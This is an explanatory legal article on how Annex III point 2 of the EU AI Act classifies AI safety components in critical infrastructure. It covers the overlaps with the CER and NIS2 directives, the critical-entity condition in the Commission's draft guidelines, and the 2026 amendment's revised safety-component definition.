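# AI in critical infrastructure under Annex III, point 2, of the EU AI Act

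## What point 2 says and when it applies

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, leaves most AI systems unregulated, and places its strictest requirements on a category in between, high-risk AI systems. Organisations may sell or use these systems in the EU only if the systems meet the requirements in Chapter III of the Act. Annex III lists uses of AI that make a system high-risk, grouped into eight areas, including biometrics and the administration of justice. Point 2 covers critical infrastructure.

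Whether an AI system falls under point 2 affects the legal duties of water companies, data centres and the firms that sell software to them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, at least where the state has identified the utility as critical. High-risk systems may still be sold and used, but the supplier must show before the first sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the utility has duties of its own as the user. The guidelines do not treat an AI system that predicts the load on a telecommunications network as high-risk, so Chapter III places no duties on its supplier or user.

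### The wording and its origin

Point 2 covers AI systems that their providers intend as "safety components" in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024). These are six separate sectors. The European Commission's help page for companies, *Critical Infrastructure*, misstates the list by referring to critical digital infrastructure "such as road traffic", so anyone who classifies a system should work from the Act.

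A safety component is, roughly, a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (here "the 2026 amendment"), rewrote that definition but did not change the wording of point 2.

Point 2 exists because, according to Recital 55 of the Act, the failure of such systems may endanger the lives and health of large numbers of people and noticeably disrupt everyday social and economic life. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. The recital's concern with disruption has limited effect, because the definition of a safety component covers health, safety and property but does not mention social or economic disruption. The European Commission's draft guidelines therefore exclude a traffic-analytics platform, even though it may affect the availability of services.

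The Commission's 2021 proposal listed road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Parliament and the Council added critical digital infrastructure while negotiating the text. Recital 55 reflects this later addition. It ties critical digital infrastructure to point 8 of the annex to the CER Directive, which the Parliament and the Council adopted only in December 2022, but includes no such reference for the five older sectors. Article 3(62) of the Act, however, takes its general definition of critical infrastructure from the same directive. It is therefore open to argument how much of the directive carries over into point 2, and above all whether the operator must be one that a Member State has identified as critical.

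### The CER and NIS2 Directives

Two other EU laws, both from December 2022, matter throughout. The CER Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2557, is meant to keep essential services running through all kinds of disruption, including floods, accidents and sabotage. It binds critical entities, which are operators that a Member State has formally identified as critical. Essential services, such as drinking water supply and electricity distribution, are set out in an EU list that the Commission adopted in 2023. The NIS2 Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers only cybersecurity but applies to more operators. It protects the security of network and information systems, which the European Union (2024) defines as their ability to withstand events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data and services. It binds "essential" and "important" entities, and most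 operators fall into one of these classes because of their sector and size, without any individual decision by the state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds detailed technical requirements for some digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres and operators of the domain name system.

The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly, while the two directives apply to operators through national laws, so their details differ between countries. The directives also regulate the operator as an organisation, whereas point 2 concerns a particular AI system. A water company can therefore have duties under all three laws because of one piece of software, or under NIS2 alone.

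### Two routes to high-risk status

Point 2 belongs to the second of two routes by which an AI system becomes high-risk. The first, under Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers a system that is itself a product regulated by EU safety legislation, or that its provider intends as a safety component of one. The product must also be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the legal requirements. The second route, under Article 6(2) and Annex III, covers systems intended for any of a list of uses. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can extend it only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, under conditions set by the Act. A system on the list is still exempt under Article 6(3) if it performs only narrow or preparatory tasks and poses no significant risk.

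A supplier who concludes that a system falls outside point 2 must still check Annex I. The European Commission names radio equipment, cableway installations, civil aviation and rail as fields where Annex I may cover systems that point 2 does not. Rail is the clearest example, because the only kind of traffic point 2 mentions is road traffic.

The consequences of the first route depend on which section of Annex I lists the product legislation. The Act's own requirements for high-risk systems apply to products under Section A, which include cableways and radio equipment. Section B covers civil aviation and rail, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly. The EU is instead to write corresponding requirements into each sector's legislation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the safety rules for AI in machines will come through the Machinery Regulation.

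The amendment also narrowed the first route. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product no longer counts if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of the radio spectrum. This affects the Commission's radio-equipment example, because a supplier of connected metering or control equipment now has to check why its product needs the assessment before concluding that the product counts.

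Some systems qualify by both routes because they fall under Section A product legislation and also under a use in Annex III. The provider of such a system follows only the conformity assessment procedure of the product legislation.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. The definitions of provider and deployer appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the amended text. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing for it. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. For the systems point 2 covers, the provider will usually be a technology vendor and the deployer will usually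 be the infrastructure operator.

A grid operator that develops a system for its own control room "puts it into service" under the Act and is then both its provider and its deployer. If an operator buys a system that is not high-risk and changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the operator also becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is in the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation. The provider makes the assessment itself before the system reaches the market, so a system can be classified before anyone uses it. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, supervise the assessment.

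This gives vendors some control over the outcome, but only to a limited extent. The European Commission takes the view, in the general part of its draft guidelines, that a provider who presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses intends those uses too. A disclaimer in the terms of service will not help if the rest of the marketing contradicts it. Suppose a vendor sells anomaly-detection software for "any industrial process" and excludes safety functions in its terms, but its brochure mostly shows waterworks where the software shuts down failing pumps. On the Commission's approach, the brochure would probably outweigh the disclaimer. Requiring a human to confirm each shutdown would not change the result, since human involvement does not change a system's purpose. At most, human involvement is relevant to the Article 6(3) filter, as part of the evidence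 that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

### Dates of application and the reasons for the delay

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and Annex I, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A supplier whose product falls under Annex I and not point 2 therefore has eight months longer.

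The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Section 1 contains Article 6, the classification rule. No system is therefore legally high-risk under point 2 until December 2027, and an operator that classifies its systems now is preparing for a future duty. Systems already on the market by that date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The postponement does not apply to the CER and NIS2 Directives.

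According to Recital 40 of the amendment, the legislators postponed the rules because technical standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and Member States were late in setting up the enforcement authorities. They concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have made the rules less likely to work and raised compliance costs by more than the earlier date was worth.

Harmonised standards translate the Act's broad requirements into technical specifications, and if a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026. The bodies missed that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality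 management at providers, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

So the main cause of the delay remains, but the new dates are fixed. Recital 40 calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in good time, but the dates in the amended Article 113 do not depend on whether they are. A provider of safety software for a gas network may have to demonstrate compliance in December 2027 while some of the standards are still missing. It would then have to show from the text of the Act how it meets each requirement.

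### The status of the Commission's guidelines

The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the Commission did not release a draft for consultation until 19 May. The consultation was to close on 23 June. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended it to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

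There is no sign that the Commission had adopted final guidelines on classification by early December 2026. Its help page on point 2 still referred readers to the "draft Guidelines" in September. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists a new draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments but no final guidelines on classification. These sources don't rule out adoption, so anyone about to classify a system should check again.

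The May draft is also partly out of date. It anticipates the new application dates but still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already on the market, a date the amendment has since replaced. It also predates by two months the published definition of a safety component, the concept that decides most cases under point 2.

The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that the guidelines will not be binding, even in final form, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to show them its reasons in writing. That seems right, and the company may have to rely on those written reasons for a long time. The Court usually rules on such questions when a national court refers a dispute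 to it, and disputes over duties under point 2 can hardly arise before those duties apply.

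## Which infrastructure and operators are covered

Whoever classifies a system under point 2 must first establish which sector the system will be used in. A system used outside the six sectors falls outside point 2, however many lives depend on it. The AI Act only names the sectors, so their limits come from the CER Directive and its list of essential services. The draft guidelines also require the operator to be a critical entity, a condition that appears in none of these texts. This condition is likely to determine whether point 2 covers a system in far more cases than the sector limits will.

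### The chain of definitions

Article 3(62) of the AI Act uses the definition of critical infrastructure in Article 2(4) of the CER Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022). The definition covers an asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or a part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service, so a single pumping station can qualify. Article 2(5) of the directive defines an essential service as one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

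The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) lists the services in the directive's eleven sectors and the type of operator that provides each one. The list is not exhaustive, and Member States may add services that matter in their own country. According to Recital 5, a listed activity counts only if it also meets the directive's definition, which requires it to be crucial. Data centre services are listed, for example, but a data centre that stores only one retailer's old invoices would be unlikely to qualify.

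Point 2 covers only some of the sectors in the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. It leaves out banking, health care, air and rail transport, food and space. A hospital can therefore be a critical entity without point 2 covering the AI systems it uses to treat patients.

### The six areas

In its draft guidelines the European Commission matches each area in point 2 to entries on the list of essential services.

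| Area in point 2 | Services that count | Outside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Critical digital infrastructure | Internet exchange points, domain name system services, top-level domain registries, cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks, trust services, public communications networks and services | Root name servers |
| Road traffic | Traffic management by road authorities, intelligent transport systems | Waterways; traffic management that is not an essential part of a public body's work |
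| Supply of water | Drinking water supply and distribution; waste water collection, treatment and disposal | Either service where it is not an essential part of the company's business |
| Supply of gas | Supply, distribution, transmission, storage, liquefied natural gas, production, purchase, refining | Oil |
| Supply of heating | District heating and district cooling | No express exclusion |
| Supply of electricity | Supply, distribution, transmission, generation, storage, market operators, demand response, aggregation | Hydrogen; nuclear-specific parts of power plants |

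Some of these entries stretch the wording of point 2. Most people would not call sewage treatment the supply of water, and the European Commission's only sewage example is an AI system that predicts overflows affecting drinking water, which the draft treats as part of drinking-water distribution. The operator of a treatment plant with no connection to drinking water could argue that point 2 does not cover it, although the draft would include it. District cooling is also a stretch, since point 2 mentions only heating. Electricity market operators, the power exchanges that run day-ahead and intraday trading, fit the wording better, but including them will rarely matter because trading software seldom protects anyone from physical harm.

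The draft expressly excludes hydrogen only from the electricity area. Hydrogen also falls outside the gas area, because the European Commission lists it as a separate subsector and the draft defines the gas area by the gas subsector alone. If a company converted a pipeline from natural gas to hydrogen, the AI system that detects its leaks would no longer fall under point 2, even though the leaks would be no less dangerous.

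Recital 5 of the CER Directive allows electricity generation to include the electricity transmission parts of a nuclear power plant but excludes the specifically nuclear elements, which the treaties and other EU law cover. The European Commission follows this division, so an AI safety component for the reactor is outside point 2, while one for the plant's electrical equipment "could be included".

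Not all of the draft's examples for road traffic fit its own limits. The draft excludes waterways but covers a system that links water levels to the management of locks if it protects roads from flooding, which is consistent. However, the European Commission also includes a real-time translation tool for transport staff because it contributes to the safety of public transport. Public transport is a separate subsector on the list of essential services, and the draft elsewhere limits the road traffic category to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems. A bus company is normally neither, so it can't safely rely on the example to decide whether its own systems are covered.

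### How Member States identify critical entities

Articles 5 to 7 of the CER Directive set out how Member States identify critical entities. By 17 January 2026 each Member State had to assess the risks to essential services on its territory, from natural disasters to sabotage, and adopt a strategy to make critical entities more resilient. It then had until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical entities in each sector. An operator qualifies if it provides an essential service, if it operates and has its critical infrastructure in that Member State, and if an incident would significantly disrupt that service or others that depend on it.

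States have most of their discretion in applying the last criterion. The directive requires them to consider how many users rely on the operator, how far other sectors depend on its service, how severe and how long the effects of an incident could be, its market share, the area affected, and whether others could provide the service instead. The directive sets no numerical thresholds for these factors. A state may set its own and must report them to the Commission, but it may do so in aggregated form.

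The state must notify an operator within one month of identifying it. It must also review its list at least every four years, and can add or remove operators. Article 8 of the CER Directive exempts critical entities in digital infrastructure from most of the directive, because NIS2 already imposes equivalent duties on them. If the draft guidelines are right, being identified under the directive might therefore affect a data centre operator mainly through the AI Act.

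Many states have been slow to implement the 2022 directive and identify the entities it covers. The deadline for national laws passed in October 2024, but most governments had still not implemented the directive in September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*. Portugal's civil emergency planning council, which identifies the entities there, said in August 2026 that the work would take "months" (Executive Digest's *Portugal atrasa definição das infraestruturas críticas em plena ameaça de ciberataques* (2026)). Denmark was also still identifying operators almost four months after the July deadline, according to a minister's reply to parliament reported in Teige's *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline* (2026).

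It is hard to establish how many operators the other states have identified. Member States must send the Commission the number of critical entities for each sector and service, but Article 7 does not require anyone to publish the figures, and no national count had been found by early December 2026.

### Critical entities and the NIS2 categories

Every critical entity under the CER Directive is automatically an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size, and the authorities that identify it must give its name to the NIS2 authorities within a month. Operators often know their NIS2 status long before they hear about the CER Directive, but an essential or important entity is not necessarily a critical entity, and most are probably not.

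NIS2 relies mainly on sector and size, so nobody has to assess what would happen if a company failed. It covers 18 sectors (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*) and generally applies to companies in them with at least 50 employees, or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. A large cloud provider is an essential entity because of its size, but a state could decline to identify it as critical if its customers could easily move to a competitor. A waterworks with ten employees would usually be too small for NIS2. But if it is the only source of drinking water on an island, the state may well identify it as critical, because the CER criteria expressly mention isolated areas. It would then also become an essential entity.

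### The critical-entity condition

The European Commission reads the reference to the CER Directive in Article 3(62) to mean that a system is high-risk under point 2 only if it is "used by an entity identified as a critical entity", and it repeats this condition for all six areas. On this reading, the great majority of NIS2 entities could run AI safety components without any duties under Chapter III, unless the system is high-risk on other grounds.

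Limiting coverage to operators identified under the CER Directive has advantages. The definition of critical infrastructure sets no minimum size, and almost every pump in a village waterworks is necessary for that village's water supply. Identification provides a limit that fits Recital 55's concern with large numbers of people. The definitions also leave open whether a listed service is really crucial. The CER procedure is the obvious place to decide that, and the operator, at least, will know the result.

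Eurelectric (2025), the association of the European electricity industry, warned in a consultation ten months before the draft that compliance could force companies to shut down useful algorithms for lack of resources. Eurelectric was arguing for a narrow definition of a safety component and has an obvious interest in the outcome. Still, the warning is most plausible for small operators, which the critical-entity condition would mostly spare.

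The wording of the law, however, suggests that infrastructure can be critical even if no Member State has identified its operator as a critical entity. The CER Directive defines "critical entity" and "critical infrastructure" separately, and only the first definition requires identification by a Member State. The AI Act refers to the second. In addition, one of the directive's criteria for identifying an operator is that "its critical infrastructure" is on the state's territory. This test would be circular if an operator could have critical infrastructure only after the state had identified it. Recital 55 of the AI Act supports the same reading, because the part of the directive's annex it refers to lists types of operator rather than operators that a state has identified.

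The condition that the customer be a critical entity also fits badly with classification by intended purpose, which the provider has to settle before the first sale. The state decides whether a customer is a critical entity and can later reverse that decision. The intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", which arguably covers a type of customer, such as water utilities. That reading works less well for a legal status that can change while the system, the network and the people who depend on it all stay the same.

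The European Commission's draft is inconsistent about this condition. In the general statement, the Commission asks who uses the system, but for the individual areas it mostly asks whether the system is "intended to be used" by a critical entity. Only the "intended" wording allows a system to be classified before anyone uses it.

Providers may also be unable to find out whether an operator is a critical entity. The CER Directive requires each state to list its critical entities but does not require it to publish the list, and it restricts the exchange of confidential information even between authorities. Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act may have the same problem, because Article 6 of the directive ensures that the NIS2 authorities receive the names but does not mention the AI Act authorities, which in some countries will be different bodies.

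Finally, the same system could be high-risk in one country and not in its neighbour. Identification will not be uniform, because thresholds are national and some states are months behind. The European Commission nevertheless says in the draft that classification under Annex III has a uniform effect in all Member States. If a state had identified no water utilities by December 2027, no AI system in its water supply would be high-risk under point 2. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, has warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application of the Act, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. Better examples would not fix the inconsistency caused by the identification condition.

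In its draft, the European Commission responds to the objection about confidentiality that a provider may choose to build systems that meet the high-risk requirements whoever the customer is, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its tender or contract without revealing why. Other operators may make the same demand for reasons of security, governance or liability, so the demand need not reveal that the customer is a critical entity. The Commission adds that contracts for critical infrastructure often already contain confidentiality safeguards.

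An operator can keep its status secret by asking for a compliant system in its tender, provided that enough other operators do the same. But the provider then has to rely on its customers' requests to classify its product. If a critical entity forgets to ask, the provider may have sold it a high-risk system without meeting the requirements, and would have no way of knowing. A tender also doesn't help with software that the operator bought before the state identified it as a critical entity.

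The text alone is better read as not requiring identification. Such a condition may be sensible, but it seems to be one the legislators could have written and did not. The Commission's draft supports a provider who relies on the condition, but the provider would still be taking a risk in court.

### One pressure monitor, two water utilities

Suppose that in 2028 a vendor sells the same AI pressure monitor to two water utilities. The state has identified utility A as a critical entity but not utility B. Both are large enough to be essential entities under NIS2, so their NIS2 status does not distinguish them. The monitor is a safety component, as the draft guidelines assume for such systems, and the Article 6(3) filter does not exempt it.

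If actual use determines the classification, the monitor is high-risk at A and not at B. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft this way in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which places the same system outside the scope when an operator without critical-entity status deploys it. The vendor would have to meet the Chapter III requirements for only one of two identical products. If the state adds B to its list at the next review, B's monitor becomes high-risk although nobody has modified it. The Act's rule on operators who change a system's purpose does not obviously apply, because B has not changed the monitor's purpose.

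If intended use determines whether the monitor is high-risk, its classification depends on how the vendor describes it. A brochure that offers the monitor to "water networks of every size" includes critical entities among the intended customers, so the product is high-risk wherever the vendor sells it, including at Utility B. The vendor could avoid this by consistently excluding critical entities in its instructions and marketing. Utility A would then have to buy a different product or risk becoming the provider itself.

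If identification is irrelevant, as the wording of the definitions suggests, the monitor is high-risk at both utilities, because both need their networks to supply drinking water.

A vendor that sells to utilities of all kinds would be prudent to build one version that meets the requirements. Under two of the three readings it must meet them anyway, and under the first it must do so as soon as one customer is a critical entity. The condition is more useful to vendors whose customers are all small. An operator that develops its own system can also apply the condition much more easily, because it is also the provider and knows whether the state has identified it as a critical entity.

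## Which AI systems count as safety components

An AI system in one of the six sectors is high-risk under point 2 only if its provider intends it as a safety component. On the Commission's reading, the operator must also be a critical entity. Article 3(14) of the Act defines "safety component", and the 2026 amendment added two paragraphs to Article 6 that adjust what the term covers. Recital 55 describes the safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly than the definition does, and the draft guidelines are narrower still. For some systems, whether they count as safety components depends on which of these texts prevails.

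### The definition before and after the 2026 amendment

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The 2024 text already contained both tests but did not explain what a safety function was. The amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

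An AI system that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main passes the purpose test. Software that runs the pumps as cheaply as possible does not, but it passes the failure test if an error could burst the main and flood a street.

Recital 7 of the amendment states that the old definition was unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than was justified. The new Article 6(1a) therefore excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. Both paragraphs apply throughout the Act, so they cover infrastructure as well as products.

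Article 6(1b), unlike the definition, does not mention property. If an error in the pump software could only wreck the machinery in an unstaffed pumping station, Article 6(1a) probably excludes the software, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion. A regulator could still argue that controlling machinery that can destroy itself is not a "non-safety" aspect.

A provider can take the questions in this order:

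1. Is the system's intended purpose to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property? If so, it is a safety component.
2. If not, would its failure endanger anyone's health and safety? If so, it is a safety component even if its only purpose is optimisation.
3. Would its failure endanger only property? Then it is a safety component unless its use is solely for the non-safety aspects in Article 6(1a).
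4. If the system is a safety component so far, do Recital 55 or the draft guidelines point the other way, or does the Article 6(3) filter exempt it?

### Recital 55 and the cybersecurity exclusion

Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of persons and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Their failure might directly endanger the infrastructure, and so people and property. The recital's examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A fire alarm is there to prevent harm, but a data centre can process data without it.

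The recital's description fits the purpose test much better than the failure test, because software that runs a pump or a power line may be both necessary for it to work and very dangerous when it fails. Where the recital and the articles conflict, the articles should prevail, because the Court of Justice has consistently held that a recital cannot justify departing from the operative text.

The exclusion of components intended solely for cybersecurity is also based only on the recital. The European Commission's examples include a honeypot (a decoy that lures attackers), a tool that engages attackers to learn their methods, and systems that detect unauthorised access or suspicious email addresses. The Commission also excludes a system that monitors an energy grid's communication networks for intrusions, and notes that this system operates independently of the technology that controls the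 physical grid.

That independence may be decisive for an intrusion detector that can block commands to a gas valve on its own, if a false alarm could leave the valve stuck in a dangerous position. The detector's purpose is still cybersecurity, but Article 6(1b) has no exception for cybersecurity. In the part of the draft on regulated products, the European Commission accepts that cybersecurity components can meet the failure test, and it limits the exclusion to critical infrastructure. A vendor could therefore cite the recital to argue that such a detector is not a safety component, but the article counts against that argument. The operator's duties under NIS2 are the same either way.

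### The six safety functions in the draft guidelines

According to paragraph 184 of the draft, an AI system is a safety component in critical infrastructure "only if" it performs one of six functions. It may detect situations that could directly cause physical harm, or maintenance needs that could do so if neglected. It may prevent harm, for example by stopping equipment from starting when something is abnormal, or limit harm by adjusting how the equipment runs. It may mitigate the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop. It may also control or supervise another system that performs a safety function.

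The Commission's approach, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls a "narrow gateway", is narrower than the Act because the words "only if" exclude the failure test. For products, however, the Commission treats the two tests as alternatives. It counts software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, and it applies the same reasoning to lift doors, lane assistance in cars and crop spraying. The danger must be more than theoretical, but failure includes missed detections, false alarms and late responses.

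Article 3(14) refers to components "of a product or of an AI system", and a water network is not obviously either. But this wording doesn't justify the difference, because it applies to both tests. If it excluded infrastructure from the failure test, it would also exclude it from the purpose test, and point 2 would cover almost nothing.

The draft also ties most of the six functions to the physical integrity of the infrastructure, whereas Recital 55 mentions the health and safety of persons as an alternative. An AI system that detects bacteria in drinking water protects people but not the infrastructure. It passes the purpose test and fits the recital, but on a literal reading it performs none of the functions in paragraph 184. However, the Commission includes a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, which is also a contamination risk, so a provider of water-quality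 software would be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

Paragraph 185 excludes components designed solely to prevent either non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties. The Commission also gives perimeter protection for electricity infrastructure, using cameras, radar and drone control, as an example of a high-risk system. This example is hard to reconcile with the second exclusion, because protecting a perimeter mostly means keeping third parties out.

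Under paragraph 186, classification should also take account of any redundant or backup system that could prevent the harm. This is reasonable because a fault matters less if another system catches it. But a provider has to classify its system before the first sale, when it may not know what backups its customers have. The provider could address this by requiring in its instructions that customers run the system only alongside an independent shut-off.

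However, having a backup can't settle whether a system is a safety component. Suppose a gas company installs two AI leak detectors, each able to close the valve if the other fails. If having a backup were enough to exclude a system, neither detector would be a safety component, because each is the other's backup.

### Why the Article 6(3) filter rarely helps

The filter exempts a system listed in Annex III if it is intended only to perform a narrow procedural task, to improve the result of a completed human activity, to detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, or to prepare an assessment. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly and rejects any separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, so a provider can't rely on low risk alone. The filter doesn't apply to a system that profiles natural persons.

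The conditions for exemption suit office work, such as processing applications and files. The Commission's examples include sorting school applications by grade and converting scanned visa documents into text. Safety components usually produce warnings or commands. Under the Commission's interpretation, a system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation is not doing preparatory work, and one that scores or ranks its input is doing more than a narrow procedural task. Software that ranks control-room alarms by urgency would therefore meet neither condition. Software that only converts sensor readings into a common format might qualify, but it would seldom be a safety component.

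Under Recital 22 of the amendment, a provider that uses the filter must still document its assessment before the sale and register the system in an EU database. The provider is better off if it can show that the system is not a safety component.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and can be updated. Its examples for point 2 are listed below, except for the general cybersecurity tools mentioned above.

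| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in cloud computing centres | Network load prediction; network optimisation; trouble-ticket management; help with technical user guides |
| Road traffic | Traffic-light adjustment; traffic control that communicates with road users; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides; linking water levels to lock management; real-time translation for transport staff | Traffic-flow analytics; predictive maintenance as one of several safety measures |
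| Water | Pressure sensors; prediction of sewage overflows affecting drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Perimeter protection; anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical grid functions | Demand forecasting; consumption forecasts and recommendations; outage warnings; anomaly analysis for later improvements; 15-minute imbalance forecasts; checks on meter installation; cybersecurity monitoring |

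The digital examples are the easiest to accept. The fire alarm controller directly protects the building and the people in it. A wrong load prediction may slow the network or drop connections, but it would cause physical harm only through other events, such as a failed emergency call.

In its road traffic examples, the Commission treats a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not an analytics platform that provides insights without directly triggering any change. This distinction between acting and informing does not fit the other examples. A pressure sensor and a system that detects heavy objects on a bridge only inform, yet both count as high-risk. The Commission classifies patrol robots in heating plants as not high-risk because they can only detect, although detection is the first of the six functions. Its draft also does not address the risk that a moving robot might hit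 a worker if its AI failed, which the failure test would cover.

The electricity examples include two anomaly detectors with nearly the same description. The high-risk one supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability and shutdown procedures. The other, which is not high-risk, analyses data from operating the grid, for instance as a basis for future improvements. Helping an operator decide whether to shut down a line is different from helping engineers plan upgrades, but the Commission blurs this difference by adding that the second detector merely enriches decision-making because a human operator checks the anomalies. The first detector also supports human decisions, and elsewhere in the draft the Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

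The outage-warning system is not high-risk partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. A better reason for excluding it is that an outage is normally a loss of service and only sometimes a physical danger. The first reason is weaker because it also applies to a fire alarm, which does not start a fire when it is faulty. With both systems, the danger is a missed warning. The Commission relies on that danger in its bridge example, where an undetected overload could bring down a bridge while people are on it.

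Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines is outside point 2, although detecting a need for maintenance is one of the six functions. The Commission reasons that the tool does not directly control safety functions and that the existing safety systems keep working independently. This exclusion is consistent with the listed function if the function covers only tools that operators depend on to detect dangerous defects. A tool that supplements regular inspections would then be outside point 2. A tool that a vendor markets as a replacement for inspections would probably be covered, since a missed crack might stay hidden until the pipe ruptured, and a shut-off valve can only limit the damage from a rupture.

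Systems that forecast grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals are the hardest case. The Commission concedes that errors could mislead the operator and the market, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it excludes these systems because they have no direct link to potential harm. The exclusion is defensible because the operator's decisions, balancing reserves and emergency power at places such as hospitals all stand between a bad forecast and an injury. However, the failure test does not contain the word "directly", so the exclusion relies on Recital 55.

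### Functioning and safe operation

The Commission excludes the traffic analytics platform partly because "traffic systems can function without it". Yet under Recital 55, one feature of a safety component is that the system can function without it. In the bridge example, the Commission counts this in favour of treating the detector as a safety component, describing the detector as not needed for managing the bridge and "comparable to an emergency button".

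Distinguishing functioning from safe operation resolves part of the conflict. A bridge still carries traffic without the detector, but less safely, while losing the analytics platform makes traffic flow less smoothly without making it more dangerous. The Commission comes close to this distinction when it excludes predictive maintenance for roads as "not essential for the safe operation of the system". On this reading, the analytics platform falls outside point 2 because it does not protect anyone, and the remark that traffic can function without it is unnecessary.

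The distinction does not resolve every example. If a safety component had to be essential for safe operation, most extra layers of protection would not qualify, including the emergency button. Traffic-light control has the opposite problem, since the lights arguably can't function without something to control them. The backup rule would also count against including it, because signal controllers usually have a separate safeguard against conflicting green lights.

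The failure test explains the traffic examples better. The Commission says a key advantage of the system that communicates with road users is smoother flow on busy roads, but it classifies the system as high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions and block ambulances. The Commission is applying the failure test to infrastructure here without naming it. It would find it hard to justify not applying the same test to control software in other sectors.

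### Voltage and frequency control

*Being Accountable is Smart* (Volkova, Anapyanova et al., 2024) identifies a group of AI systems that Recital 55 seems to miss. A power grid works only while its voltage and frequency stay within narrow limits, and AI can help keep them there. The grid needs this control both to function and to stay safe, so the safety function can't be separated from the rest. The same can be true of load balancing and stability assessment. If a safety component must be something the infrastructure can function without, these systems escape the high-risk rules, although their failure could be serious.

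The researchers, from the University of Passau, trace the problem to a definition that is too focused on products and resembles the one in the Machinery Directive. A machine often has a separate guard or stop button, but in a grid the same algorithm may both run the system and protect it. They call the result a grey zone and propose a delegated act for the sector that would ensure accountability for AI services from planning to operation.

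Their criticism of the recital is convincing, but they treat the recital as the definition. The failure test in Article 3(14) could already cover these systems in 2024, because it does not depend on whether a component is necessary. The 2026 amendment strengthens this argument, because Article 6(1b) now provides that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", with no exception for necessary ones.

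The amendment leaves some cases unsettled, such as voltage control. A provider can now cite Article 6(1a) and present voltage control as automation or performance optimisation, and a regulator would then have to show that a failure would endanger people. A blackout may not be enough to show this, at least under the Commission's approach to imbalance forecasts, but a control error that overheats equipment and starts fires should be sufficient.

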